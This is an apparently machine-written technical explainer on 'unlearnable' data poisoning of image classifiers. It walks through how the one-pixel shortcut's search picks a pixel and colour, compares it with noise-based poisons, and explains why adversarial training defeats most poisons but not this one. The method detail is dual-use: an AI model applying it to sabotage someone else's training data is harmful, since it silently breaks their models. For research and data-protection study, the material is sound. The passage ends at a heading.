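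The pixel ends up the same colour in every image of the class, but the search also rewards a steady distance between that colour and the original one. The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so a colour far from the original is usually far from its surroundings too. If the distance is steady, the pixel stands out by a similar amount in every image, and a small convolutional filter can respond to it in all of them. Wu and colleagues say only that they want to highlight the pixel in each image so that it easily attracts the network.

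### What the score favours

Each of the eight colours has an opposite, such as yellow for blue or white for black. The distances from any pixel to a colour and to its opposite add up to 3. At a given position, the distances to the two colours therefore have the same variance, and the colour with the larger mean distance gets the higher score.

Candidate A could not win a full search, because the opposite colour at the same position would have distances of 2.1, 2.2 and 2.0, and a score of 315. The winner's mean distance is always at least 1.5, half the maximum. Once the program has discarded the weaker colour of each pair, the remaining means differ by at most a factor of two. The variances can differ by much more, so they largely decide the result.

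The formula also tends to give strong colours higher scores than black and white. For example, if a pixel is grey in three images, with all three channels at 0.6 in the first, 0.7 in the second and 0.8 in the third, its distances to black are 1.8, 2.1 and 2.4, which gives a score of 35. Its distances to blue are smaller, at 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8, but they vary less, so the score is 255. They vary less because, as the pixel gets brighter, its red and green values move away from blue while its blue value moves closer, which cancels part of the change. The three channels in photographs usually rise and fall together, so the search should often end with a colour such as blue or yellow.

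In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues describe the method as finding the pixels that cause the largest shift in the distribution and maximising their values. This is only roughly right, because the search can select a smaller shift if it is more consistent, and it sets some channels to 0 instead of maximising them.

### Why the search is cheap

Wu and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 this way in about 30 seconds, compared with about half an hour for error-minimising noise. Unlike that noise, the pixel can be found without a surrogate network or gradients. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so scoring 8,192 candidates requires computing about 41 million distances per class, each a sum of three differences.

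The search could take even less computation. Every candidate value is 0 or 1, so the distance in each channel is either the pixel value or 1 minus it. The scores of all eight colours at a position can therefore be computed from the means, variances and covariances of the three channels, which a program can collect in one pass through the images.

Yu and colleagues generated their synthetic noise in under three seconds, which is less time than the one-pixel shortcut takes. Neither method uses a surrogate model, so the result doesn't depend on a surrogate's architecture.

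### Is the full problem NP-hard?

Wu and colleagues restrict the search to eight colours because, they write, the full problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. They give no proof, and the description doesn't seem to fit the choice of a single pixel. With 256 levels per channel there are about 16.8 million colours, so each CIFAR-10 class has about 17 billion possible combinations of position and colour. A program could check them all, and the number grows only in proportion to the number of pixels in the image.

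The term "NP-hard" may have been meant for a more general problem. Choosing several pixels together is much harder, because a CIFAR-10 image has 523,776 possible pairs of positions, about 178 million triples and more than 10²³ sets of ten. Problems of this type are often NP-hard. The two-level problem of finding the change that does most harm to a trained network is also infeasible, and the score is a substitute for it. Calling the single-pixel search NP-hard doesn't affect the results, since the program checks all 8,192 candidates and finds the best.

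The restriction to eight colours also changes which pixel scores highest. Suppose that half the images in a class have a dark grey pixel at some position, with every channel at 0.3, and the other half have a light grey one, with every channel at 0.7. A medium grey of 0.5 is exactly 0.6 away from all of them, so the variance is zero and the score is infinite, although a medium grey pixel would hardly stand out. Medium grey also has an advantage under more ordinary variation, though a smaller one. If the three channels vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, medium grey scores 12 and each of the eight extreme colours scores 6.

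If all colours were allowed, the formula could produce a colour in the middle of the existing ones. The restriction to eight colours prevents this, so it probably makes the shortcut stronger as well as saving time. Division by zero is still possible. If every image of a class had the same black border, the variance there would be zero for all eight colours, and the program would need an extra rule to choose between them.

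### Could two classes get the same pixel?

The program scores each class separately, so it could give frogs and deer the same colour at the same position. The pixel would then narrow an image down to those two classes, and the network would need the rest of the image to distinguish them. If the program picked candidates at random for ten classes, the chance of any such match would be about 0.5%. But the choices aren't random. Airplanes and ships often have sky near the top of the image, for example, so the steadiest positions for the two classes could be similar.

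Indirect evidence suggests that no two classes shared a pixel on CIFAR-10. The linear model that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained fitted every one-pixel image, which would be surprising if two classes had shared a pixel. A poisoner could prevent sharing by processing the classes in order and removing each winner from the list of candidates before moving to the next class.

The score compares the new colour only with images of the same class, which is a related weakness because a good shortcut also has to be rare at that position in the other nine classes. A bright blue pixel might be far in colour from anything in the frog pictures but fairly close to the sky behind an airplane. The extreme colours reduce this risk because few pixels in photographs are pure blue or pure yellow.

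### What each part contributes

In their appendix, Wu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method to see how much each mattered. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, so lower accuracy means a stronger poison.

| How the pixel is chosen | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| No pixel changed | 94.01 |
| Full search | 15.56 |
| Search on 1% of the images, then applied to all | 32.87 |
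| Position from the search, random colours | 46.22 |
| Random position and colour, both fixed for each class | 50.67 ± 11.29 |
| Colour fixed for each class, position varies | 85.34 |

Even a random pixel cuts accuracy by about 43 points on average, because any fixed pixel ties the class to a position and a colour. The pixel found by the search cuts it by another 35, to 15.56%. The ten random runs had a standard deviation of 11.29 points, so some random pixels were much more effective than others. Wu and colleagues point out that 15.56% is more than three standard deviations below the random average, but the gap is only 3.1 standard deviations and the figure comes from a single reported result. Still, a poisoner who picked pixels at random would have to train a network on each one to find out which were effective.

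To separate the effects of position and colour, they fixed one and varied the other. With the position from the search and random colours, accuracy fell by 48 points, presumably because the network could still detect that the pixel didn't match its surroundings. With a fixed colour in varying positions, accuracy fell by only 9 points, even though the test favoured colour by changing the pixel in each image whose original colour was furthest from the new one. They also added two colours to the original eight for this test, because each of the ten classes needed its own.

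Position is therefore much more useful to the network than colour. The full method, which combines the two, causes a loss of 78 points, while the separate losses add up to only about 56.

### Searching only part of the data

Running the search on only 1% of the images tests whether the poisoner needs all of them in advance. In CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, or about 50 per class if they are evenly divided. Wu and colleagues searched this sample and applied the resulting pixels to the whole training set. Clean accuracy was 32.87%, compared with 15.56% when the search used the full set, so the poison was weaker but still more effective than the average random pixel. With a larger sample, clean accuracy was 17.07%, almost as low as with the full set.

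Small samples probably do worse because the variance is hard to estimate from few images. Among 8,192 candidates, some will appear to have low variance by chance, and a search for the highest score is likely to pick one of these.

The experiment represents a dataset that keeps growing. Someone could use the first images to choose a pixel for each class, then share those choices with people who add images later. Those contributors might also add noise, so Wu and colleagues repeated the test with random noise of up to 8/255 on all the images they had not used in the search. Accuracy was 32.10% with the small sample and 17.30% with the larger one, almost the same as without noise. Contributors would still have to agree on the pixel for each class, because the shortcut depends on all of them using the same one.

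### Earlier experiments with a planted pixel

Before 2022, several groups trained networks on images in which one pixel revealed the class. They wanted to find out what networks rely on, not to protect or sabotage data, and they chose the pixel by hand or at random.

The closest precursor is *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, by the psychologists Malhotra and Bowers (2019). They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 pixels and set one pixel in each, with a position and colour chosen at random for each class. They then fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on these images. The networks classified test images almost perfectly when the images had their own class's pixel. Accuracy fell to zero when the images had another class's pixel, and to chance when the pixel was removed.

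They also marked only three of the ten classes with a pixel. The network recognised the seven unmarked classes with nearly 90% accuracy, so it had learned to use the pictures for those. It still relied on the pixel for the other three, and scored below chance on them without it, plausibly because every training image without a pixel had belonged to an unmarked class, so the network learned to choose among those seven whenever the pixel was absent.

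Malhotra and Bowers' random pixel was more damaging than the random pixels in Wu and colleagues' test, which left about half the test images correctly classified. The difference may come from random crops and flips, which move the pixel around. Wu and colleagues used both by default, while Malhotra and Bowers don't mention using either. If this explanation is right, the search is useful mainly because it finds pixels conspicuous enough to survive these changes.

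The pixel doesn't have to be identical in every image. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, drew its position and colour for each image from a bell-shaped distribution around an average for the class. Their two networks' accuracy on images without the pixel was still close to chance, though somewhat higher for the deeper of the two.

Whether all the training images have the pixel matters much more. In another experiment, Malhotra and colleagues kept the pixel's position and colour fixed but left it out of some training images. When 90% of the images had it, accuracy on images without the pixel was about 70%, compared with about 90% after ordinary training. The network therefore learned a good deal about the objects even when only one training image in ten lacked the pixel. Weight decay, which should help a network find a more general solution, lowered accuracy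 on images without the pixel.

A pixel's position alone can be enough to reveal the class when the background is simple. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a single pixel at the left edge of each image whose position indicated the digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.80% of the test images, which lacked the pixel.

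However, a network doesn't always learn to use a perfectly predictive pixel. Hoffer, Fine and Soudry (2018), in *On the Blindspots of Convolutional Networks*, encoded the class number in one pixel of each CIFAR-10 image. The pixel was in the same position for all ten classes, and the signal was faint, at about a thousandth of the scale of the image. A 56-layer ResNet scored 84.9% with or without the signal, so it wasn't using the pixel. A decision tree, which classifies by testing individual values in sequence, used the pixel to score 100%.

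The ResNet could learn the signal when the rest of the image was blank, so the image content must have been obscuring it. This supports the decision to look for colours far from the originals. Hoffer and colleagues also trained without crops and flips, because they expected these to make most of their signals undetectable.

### The one-pixel attack on trained networks

The one-pixel shortcut is easy to confuse with an older and better-known attack. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) creates an adversarial example by searching for one pixel to change in a test image so that an already trained network misclassifies it.

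Unlike the poisoner, Su and colleagues search with differential evolution, a method that improves a set of guesses by combining them. Each guess is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The program starts with 400 random guesses and tests each by running the network to get its class probabilities. In every round it makes 400 new guesses, and each replaces its predecessor if it brings the network's output closer to the wrong answer. The search runs for up to 100 rounds, so an attack on one image with one target class can require about 40,000 evaluations of the network. The attacker needs only the probabilities, not the network's weights.

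This attack fails on many images. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, it succeeded on 22.60% to 35.20% of images, depending on the network. On a version of the test set with added noise and distortions, it succeeded on 63.53% to 72.85%. On larger ImageNet photographs, it succeeded on 16.04%.

A poisoner can use the same pixel for 5,000 images because the network learns during training to associate it with a class, so simple statistics about the images are enough to find it. An attacker at test time has to search separately for each image, because the right pixel depends on how close that image is to the network's boundary between two classes.

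*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 studies published from 2017 to 2026 and found that differential evolution is still the dominant method for the test-time search. Newer methods try to use fewer evaluations, for example by starting with the pixels that most influence the network's output or by generating a search program automatically. All these methods need a trained network to attack, so a poisoner could use them only with a surrogate. *SoK* still lists only the 2022 method for finding the poisoning pixel.

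## How far does accuracy on clean images fall?

On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel shortcut lowers clean accuracy to between 11% and 22% in most tests, compared with 10% for random guessing. These results are for ordinary training, with random crops and flips but no stronger defence, and they depend on every training image containing the altered pixel. Poisons of this kind do far less damage if a fifth of the images are clean.

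### Results by network

In 2022 Wu and colleagues trained six networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, on images with error-minimising noise added, and on images with one pixel changed. The table gives the networks' accuracy on clean test images, in per cent.

| Network | Clean training images | One-pixel shortcut | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (small convolutional) | 70.27 | 22.19 | 26.98 |
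| CVT-7-4 (compact vision transformer) | 87.46 | 18.21 | 27.60 |
| CCT-7-3×1 (compact vision transformer) | 88.98 | 17.95 | 27.06 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.01 | 15.56 | 19.58 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08 | 12.76 | 23.96 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10 | 11.45 | 23.72 |

The pixel reduced accuracy more than the noise did on all six networks. The noise worked best on ResNet-18, the surrogate used to produce it, and the other networks were 4 to 8 points more accurate than ResNet-18. The pixel needs no surrogate and shows no similar advantage on any one network.

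LeNet-5 held up best. It kept about a fifth of its accuracy above chance, while DenseNet-121 kept less than 2%.

Two other groups have repeated the ResNet-18 measurement. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) got 14.69% in *APBench*, a benchmark that runs many poisons and defences under the same settings. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) reports 22.03%, but after 60 epochs of training instead of Wu and colleagues' 200, which may explain some of the gap. A difference of a few points between two poisons means little unless the same group measured both.

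### Bigger networks and other datasets

A larger network might be expected to have room for the objects as well as the pixel. Wu and colleagues tested this with WideResNets, which are ResNets with more filters in each layer, and found no trend:

| Parameters (millions) | 0.37 | 1.47 | 5.85 | 23.36 | 93.35 | 145.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 21.20 | 14.74 | 21.75 | 18.01 | 15.36 | 18.04 |

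The largest network has almost 400 times as many parameters as the smallest and does only 3 points worse. The fluctuations among the sizes in between are probably just variation between training runs.

Wu and colleagues also poisoned the first 100 classes of ImageNet, where photographs were cropped to 224 × 224 pixels and the shortcut was one pixel in about 50,000. Accuracy fell from 76.18% to 9.68% for ResNet-18, from 75.14% to 11.48% for DenseNet-121, and from 64.26% to 10.38% for ResNet-50. The clean accuracy for ResNet-50 is unexpectedly low, because it is deeper than ResNet-18 and usually more accurate. Yu and colleagues trained both networks on the first 100 ImageNet classes and got 82.4% with ResNet-50 and 79.7% with ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues' clean ResNet-50 was probably badly tuned, in which case the true loss is larger than the 54 points they report.

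Accuracy also falls on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes and a tenth as many images in each. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* found that the pixel cut accuracy from 77.61% to 12.56%, while Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise cut it to 2.91% and autoregressive noise to 2.71%. The pixel result is still well above the 1% expected from guessing, perhaps because 100 coloured pixels are harder to tell apart than ten, especially if random crops shift them.

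Extra pixels can reduce the remaining accuracy to chance. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 15.24% with two pixels, almost the same as with one, but only 9.74% with three.

### Comparison with newer poisons

Zhu and colleagues (2026) published the most recent comparison across architectures. It covers nine poisons that alter the whole image but not the one-pixel shortcut, so the table below puts Wu and colleagues' 2022 figures for the shortcut next to three of the nine. All figures are accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, in per cent. "Mutual-information poison" is Zhu and colleagues' own method.

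| Network | One-pixel shortcut (2022) | Error-minimising noise (2026) | Adversarial examples (2026) | Mutual-information poison (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.56 | 24.17 | 11.21 | 9.95 |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.45 | 24.87 | 11.80 | 9.93 |
| Wide ResNet | 12.76 | 24.25 | 11.28 | 10.68 |
| LeNet-5 | 22.19 | 26.30 | 31.38 | 10.80 |
| Vision transformer | 18 | 27.35 | 24.21 | 15.51 |

The last row compares compact transformers in 2022 with the larger ViT-B in 2026, and the Wide ResNets differ in depth. The training settings also differed. Error-minimising noise left ResNet-18 at 24.17% accuracy in this comparison and 19.58% in the one by Wu and colleagues.

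Allowing for that margin, the one-pixel shortcut looks like a strong poison under ordinary training, but not the strongest. On every network, it does more damage than error-minimising noise and less than the mutual-information poison. It does more damage than adversarial examples to LeNet-5 and the transformers, but less to ResNet-18.

Some newer poisons are also less effective on other datasets than on CIFAR-10. One based on game theory reduced the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-18 to 12.04% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, but only to 22.79% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%.

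### What the trainer sees

Someone who watches only training accuracy will think training went well. All the networks that Wu and colleagues trained got close to 100%, because the pixel reveals the label of every training image and of any image held out from the same dataset. The only visible oddity is how quickly the networks reached that accuracy.

A very small set of clean images would reveal the problem. Out of 100 clean CIFAR-10 test images, a normal ResNet-18 should get about 94 right, and one trained on the one-pixel data about 16. Even 20 images would be enough, since the two models should get about 19 and 3 right. The trainer needs to be sure these images are clean, which means photographing and labelling them or getting them from a source the poisoner couldn't reach.

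With some poisons, a network's accuracy on clean images rises considerably early in training and then falls. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reports that, with lower learning rates and early stopping, networks trained on autoregressive noise peaked above 60%. Networks trained on sample-wise error-minimising noise peaked between 36% and 57%, depending on the network, and finished near 10%. For this reason, *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) argues that final accuracy is an incomplete measure of a poison. A trainer with a clean validation set could stop training at the peak.

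This doesn't work for every poison. With Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise, accuracy on clean images was low throughout training.

### When some of the images are clean

In all the results so far, the poisoner altered the whole training set. But a trainer will often have other images, collected before the poisoning began or taken from another source.

In 2022 Yu and colleagues poisoned a random share of CIFAR-10 and trained two ResNet-18s for each case, one on all the images and one on just the clean ones. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much the poisoned images contributed. The table gives accuracy on clean images in per cent.

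| Training images | 90% poisoned | 80% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean part only | 82.6 | 86.5 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| All, with error-minimising noise | 85.2 | 86.8 | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| All, with adversarial examples | 85.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 93.7 |
| All, with synthetic noise | 85.7 | 86.3 | 92.9 | 94.0 |

When 80% of the training images are poisoned, the trainer has 10,000 clean images and 40,000 poisoned ones. Adding the poisoned images changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.7 points, whereas 40,000 clean images would have added about 8 points. Even the 1.7-point gain may not be real, because measurements of the baseline differ by nearly as much. The year before, Fowl and colleagues measured 87.90% accuracy after training on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10, 1.4 points above Yu and colleagues' figure.

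The poison makes the images it marks nearly useless for training but hardly harms learning from the rest. A clean image has no mark, so the network can lower its loss on that image only by learning something about the object. The loss on marked images soon falls almost to zero, so later updates come mostly from the clean ones. The network learns to rely on the object when there is no mark, which is how it classifies the unmarked test images.

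Whether poisoning only part of the training set succeeds depends on the poisoner's goal. Yu and colleagues consider their noise still effective because the trainer gained little from the protected images. Qin and colleagues judged by the trained model's accuracy and concluded that low poisoning rates "mostly nullified" the poisons. Both are right, because the noise serves an owner who wants their pictures to be worthless to a stranger, but not a saboteur who wants to break the stranger's model.

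Even a very small share of clean training images can limit the fall in accuracy. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reported 75.6% accuracy when 95% of CIFAR-10 carried its strengthened version of error-minimising noise, 82.2% at 90% and 87.6% at 80%. These accuracies are close to those from training on the clean images alone.

Adding poisoned images to clean ones can even lower accuracy. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, a network trained on a clean 5% of the data (2,500 images) reached about 75% accuracy, and adding the other 95% with autoregressive noise lowered this by about 9 points. The newest test, in *When Priors Backfire* (2026), fits the general pattern. Adding poisoned images to clean ones raised accuracy only slightly, and adding the paper's own poison at shares of 10% to 30% lowered it slightly.

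### Partial poisoning with one pixel

There is little evidence on the one-pixel shortcut. Qin and colleagues tested partial poisoning with four poisons, all of which alter the whole image. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* tests the pixel in combination with defences. When 60% of the training images had the pixel and all of them were compressed as JPEGs, accuracy was 84.43%. With the same compression, accuracy was 77.33% when every image had the pixel and 85.47% when none did. Adding the pixel to 60% of the images therefore lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but the compression had already removed much of the pixel's effect.

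In the closest result without a defence, Malhotra and colleagues (2020) measured about 70% accuracy on clean images after training with a hand-planted pixel in 90% of the training images. Yu and colleagues measured about 85% with whole-image noise in the same share. The set-ups were too different to conclude that a pixel remains more effective than noise when some of the training data is clean, but this would be worth testing.

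### A poison designed for mixed data

Yu and Sakuma (2024), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, tried to make a poison that damages the model even when the trainer also has clean images. They train one copy of a surrogate network on some clean images plus the owner's images with random wrong labels, which makes it a bad classifier. At the same time, they train a second copy on the same clean images plus perturbed versions of the owner's images with the right labels. At each training step, they adjust the perturbations to move the second copy's weights closer to the first's. If this works, the perturbed images affect a model as wrongly labelled images would, even though their labels are correct.

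When the new method poisoned 80% of CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on the mixture of clean and poisoned images scored 60.2%, compared with 86% to 94% for seven older poisons. With 40% poisoned, the new method still reduced accuracy to 72.0%. Both scores are below the 82.6% that Yu and colleagues got by training on 5,000 clean images alone, so the poisoned images damaged the model, unlike in the results above.

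However, the method has to change pixel values by up to 25/255, which is about three times the usual limit and nearly a tenth of the full range. With a limit of 8/255 and 80% of the images poisoned, accuracy was still 90.9%. Yu and Sakuma also found that the poisoning is easy to detect if the trainer keeps images from different sources apart. The trainer can train one network on each source and test them all on clean images, and the network trained on the poisoned source will do very badly. This identified the poisoned source every time.

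### When only some classes are poisoned

Poisoning part of the data works much better when it covers whole classes. Yu and colleagues altered every training image in one, three or five of CIFAR-10's ten classes. With error-minimising noise, accuracy on the poisoned classes was 2.4%, 1.1% and 3.1% respectively, and accuracy on the clean classes stayed between 93.8% and 94.6%. Their synthetic noise gave almost the same results.

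Accuracy on the poisoned classes is well below the 10% expected from guessing, as in Malhotra and Bowers' test with three marked classes. This is probably because the network learns to assign unmarked pictures to the clean classes.

Even with clean test images, a trainer can miss this kind of damage unless they check the accuracy of each class separately. With one class at 2.4% and nine at 94.6%, the average is about 85%, which might look like the accuracy of a mediocre model.

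Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10's airplane class in 2026, using nine poisons other than the one-pixel shortcut. Each poison cut accuracy on airplanes from 95.9% to 4.0% or less. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 94.3% to about 95%, probably because the network almost never predicted "airplane" and so no longer misclassified birds and ships as airplanes.

The poisons worked less reliably when the poisoned class was a smaller part of the data. On CIFAR-100, where each class is 1% of the images, error-minimising noise cut accuracy on the poisoned class from 88% to 8% and Zhu and colleagues' own poison cut it to 1%, but autoregressive noise left it at 90% and the game-theoretic poison at 86%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that 1% of the data is too little for some poisons to work. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, their poison reduced accuracy on the chosen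 class from 92% to 16%, but accuracy on the other classes also fell by nearly 8 points.

### Faces

In face recognition each person is a class, so someone who alters all their own photographs poisons a whole class. Yu and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' face-recognition test with their synthetic noise, again altering the training pictures of 50 people in the WebFace dataset. The trained network recognised those 50 in unaltered photographs 13.6% of the time and everyone else more than 80% of the time. Error-minimising noise had protected the 50 about as well, but Huang and colleagues needed pictures of 100 other people, from a second dataset, to compute it, while computing the synthetic noise takes no extra pictures.

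The 50 people made up less than 0.5% of the identities, and randomly poisoning that small a share would have had no visible effect. They were protected because the training set contained no clean pictures of them. Someone with years of unaltered photographs already online is probably much less protected, because the network could learn their face from those.

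## Why does adversarial training undo most poisons but not the one-pixel shortcut?

Almost all the accuracy losses described so far occurred with ordinary training. Under adversarial training, most poisons lose nearly all their effect, but a network trained on one-pixel data still does little better than guessing. This is because adversarial training can cancel many small changes spread over an image, but not one large change.

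### The argument for the defence

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, explained why adversarial training should work against availability poisons, which they call delusive attacks. Suppose the poisoner has changed a clean image $x$ by $\delta$, and this change is no larger than the trainer's budget $\epsilon$. The trainer has only the poisoned image, $x+\delta$. Adversarial training looks for the further change $\eta$ that gives the highest loss, and one of the changes it can pick is $-\delta$, which restores the clean image. The highest loss can't be lower than the loss for that particular change:

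$$\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta+\eta),y\big)\ \ge\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta-\delta),y\big)=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)$$

The trainer doesn't need to know $\delta$ for this to hold. If the worst-case loss on a poisoned frog is 0.3, the loss on the clean frog is at most 0.3, so the network gives "frog" a probability of at least 0.74. The same bound holds for the average over the training set, so lowering the average worst-case loss on the poisoned images also lowers the maximum possible average loss on the clean ones.

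Tao and colleagues prove this for whole datasets using the ∞-Wasserstein distance. This is the furthest any image has to move to turn one dataset into the other, when the images are matched to make that furthest move as short as possible. Changing a label counts as an infinite move. A Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the poisoned dataset contains every dataset that can be made by moving each image at most $\epsilon$ and keeping its label. The distance is the same in both directions, so if the poisoned data lie within $\epsilon$ of the clean data, the ball contains the clean data. Adversarial training minimises the highest average loss on any dataset in the ball, which is at least the average loss on the clean data.

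The theorem holds for any measure of the size of a change, but only if the poison fits the budget under the measure the trainer uses.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem gives an upper bound on the clean loss, but it doesn't guarantee that training can make this bound low. A poison could stay within the budget and still keep the worst-case loss high. Some newer poisons, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, keep part of their effect under adversarial training.

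The bound can also be far above the true value. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 images, of which 95% were clean. It correctly classified 79.3% of ordinary test images but only 48.9% of test images with adversarial changes. The accuracy on adversarially changed images implies an error rate of at most 51.1% on ordinary images, but the actual rate was 20.7%. Tao and colleagues note that the bound may be loose if the trainer's budget is larger than the poisoner's, and that it no longer holds if the trainer's budget is smaller.

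Two further gaps separate the theorem from practice. First, projected gradient descent only approximates the worst change, so the measured loss may be lower than the true maximum. Second, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, a low loss on the clean versions of the training images helps only if the network also generalises to new images.

### How well it works

Error-minimising noise fits the argument well. When Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on images with this noise, using the same 8/255 budget as the noise, accuracy on clean test images rose from 19.58% to 83.02%. Adversarial training on clean images gave 82.72%, a difference of only 30 of the 10,000 test images, so the noise no longer had any visible effect.

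Tao and colleagues tested six poisons on CIFAR-10. The table shows the five they made by simple methods and compares adversarial training with training on random noise of the same maximum size. "Helpful" perturbations lower a trained network's loss instead of raising it. All figures are percentage accuracy on clean test images.

| Poison | Ordinary training | Random noise added | Adversarial training |
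|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 |
| Adversarial, sample-wise | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 |
| Helpful, sample-wise | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 |
| Adversarial, class-wise | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 |
| Helpful, class-wise | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 |
| Random pattern, class-wise | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 |

Random noise helped a little against the random patterns and hardly at all otherwise. Adversarial training restored accuracy to within about two points of its clean-data value, or slightly above it. These are single runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

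Adversarial training can work even when its budget is smaller than the poison. In another test, Tao and colleagues made perturbations with an L2 size of up to 0.5 and varied the trainer's budget. The best budget was about 0.4 for the class-wise adversarial and helpful perturbations and about 0.25 for the sample-wise ones. For the random patterns, about 0.1 was enough to remove most of the damage. The theorem gives no guarantee at these budgets, but weakening a shortcut can evidently be enough to make a network learn something else.

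Tao and colleagues also analyzed a simplified two-class example. Each input has one strong feature, which averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and many weak features, which average $\eta$ and $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is fixed and at most 1/3. With an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$, the poisoner can reverse every weak feature, turning an average of $\eta$ into $-\eta$. The best ordinary classifier then relies on the reversed features and, if there are enough of them, fails on clean data. During adversarial training with the same budget, the adversary can reverse these features again because their strength is only $\eta$. The best robust linear classifier gives them no weight and relies on the strong feature.

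The poisoner can instead raise the weak features to $3\eta$, so that the classifier relies on them too much. The adversary can then lower them to $\eta$, their original strength. Adversarial training lowers the error on clean data in both cases.

### The cost in accuracy and computing time

Adversarial training also makes a network less accurate when the data isn't poisoned. Three groups measured this drop in accuracy with a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255.

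| Group | Search steps | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) | Gradient computations per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 10 | 94.01 | 82.72 | 11 |
| Tao and colleagues | 7 | 94.62 | 85.18 | 8 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 3 | 94.37 | 87.16 | 4 |

Adversarial training takes roughly four to eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, depending on the number of search steps. The group with the fewest steps also lost the least accuracy. This may be because a shorter search finds weaker changes, but the groups' other settings differed too.

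The loss of accuracy can be larger for bigger photographs. In Weng and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.4% to 55.5%. Tao and colleagues add that adversarial training may widen accuracy gaps between groups in the data.

If every image contains error-minimising noise, adversarial training is still far better than ordinary training, with 83% accuracy instead of 20%. When the data are probably clean, using it to guard against poisoning would lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7 to 11 points.

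### A pixel outside the budget

The one-pixel shortcut still works under adversarial training. In Wu and colleagues' test, adversarial training on images with the shortcut gave 11.08% accuracy on clean images, lower than the 15.56% from ordinary training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2023 with three search steps instead of ten and got 11.77%, compared with 15.35% from ordinary training.

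Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested eleven poisoned datasets. Adversarial training brought accuracy on nine of them back to between 84.1% and 87.1%, close to the 87.16% for clean data. It failed on the other two, the one-pixel images and a dataset that combines the pixel with error-minimising noise. They say the failure is to be expected, since the poisoner puts no limit on how far the pixel can change.

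The theorem assumes that the clean image lies within the trainer's budget, but the one-pixel shortcut violates this assumption. Turning a mid-grey pixel white changes each of its values by 127/255, about 16 times the budget. During training, the adversary can darken the white pixel in a frog picture from 255 to 247 and brighten a grey one in a truck picture from 128 to 136. The two pixels still differ by 111 levels, so the network can easily tell them apart.

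Changes of this size are typical, because Wu and colleagues' search always picks a colour whose average distance from the originals is at least half the maximum.

A linear score shows the difference between the pixel and faint noise. If a classifier adds up the changes in the pixel values with weights $w$, the worst that an L-infinity adversary can do is

$$\min_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} w\cdot(\delta+\eta)=w\cdot\delta-\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$$

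If no value in the noise $\delta$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in magnitude, the signal $w\cdot\delta$ is at most $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, so an adversary who can change each value by up to $\epsilon$ can cancel it, whatever the weights. If the poisoner instead changes the three values of one pixel by 0.5 each, and the classifier uses only those values, the signal is $0.5\sum_j|w_j|$. With $\epsilon \approx 0.031$, the adversary can remove only $0.031\sum_j|w_j|$, which leaves about 94% of the signal. Deep networks aren't linear, but the calculation shows why three large changes can survive adversarial training when 3,072 small ones don't.

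A larger L-infinity budget wouldn't solve the problem. A budget of about 127/255 would let the adversary turn the white pixel grey, but it would also let the adversary turn almost any photograph into a nearly uniform grey rectangle, leaving the network nothing to learn from.

Researchers call a feature robust if it still predicts the label after the worst change within the budget. According to Tao and colleagues, adversarial training defends against poisons by stopping networks from relying too much on features that are predictive but not robust. A robust feature doesn't have to mean anything to a person. With a budget of 8/255, the pixel is a robust feature of the poisoned training images, so adversarial training doesn't stop the network from relying on it.

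### A budget shaped to the shortcut

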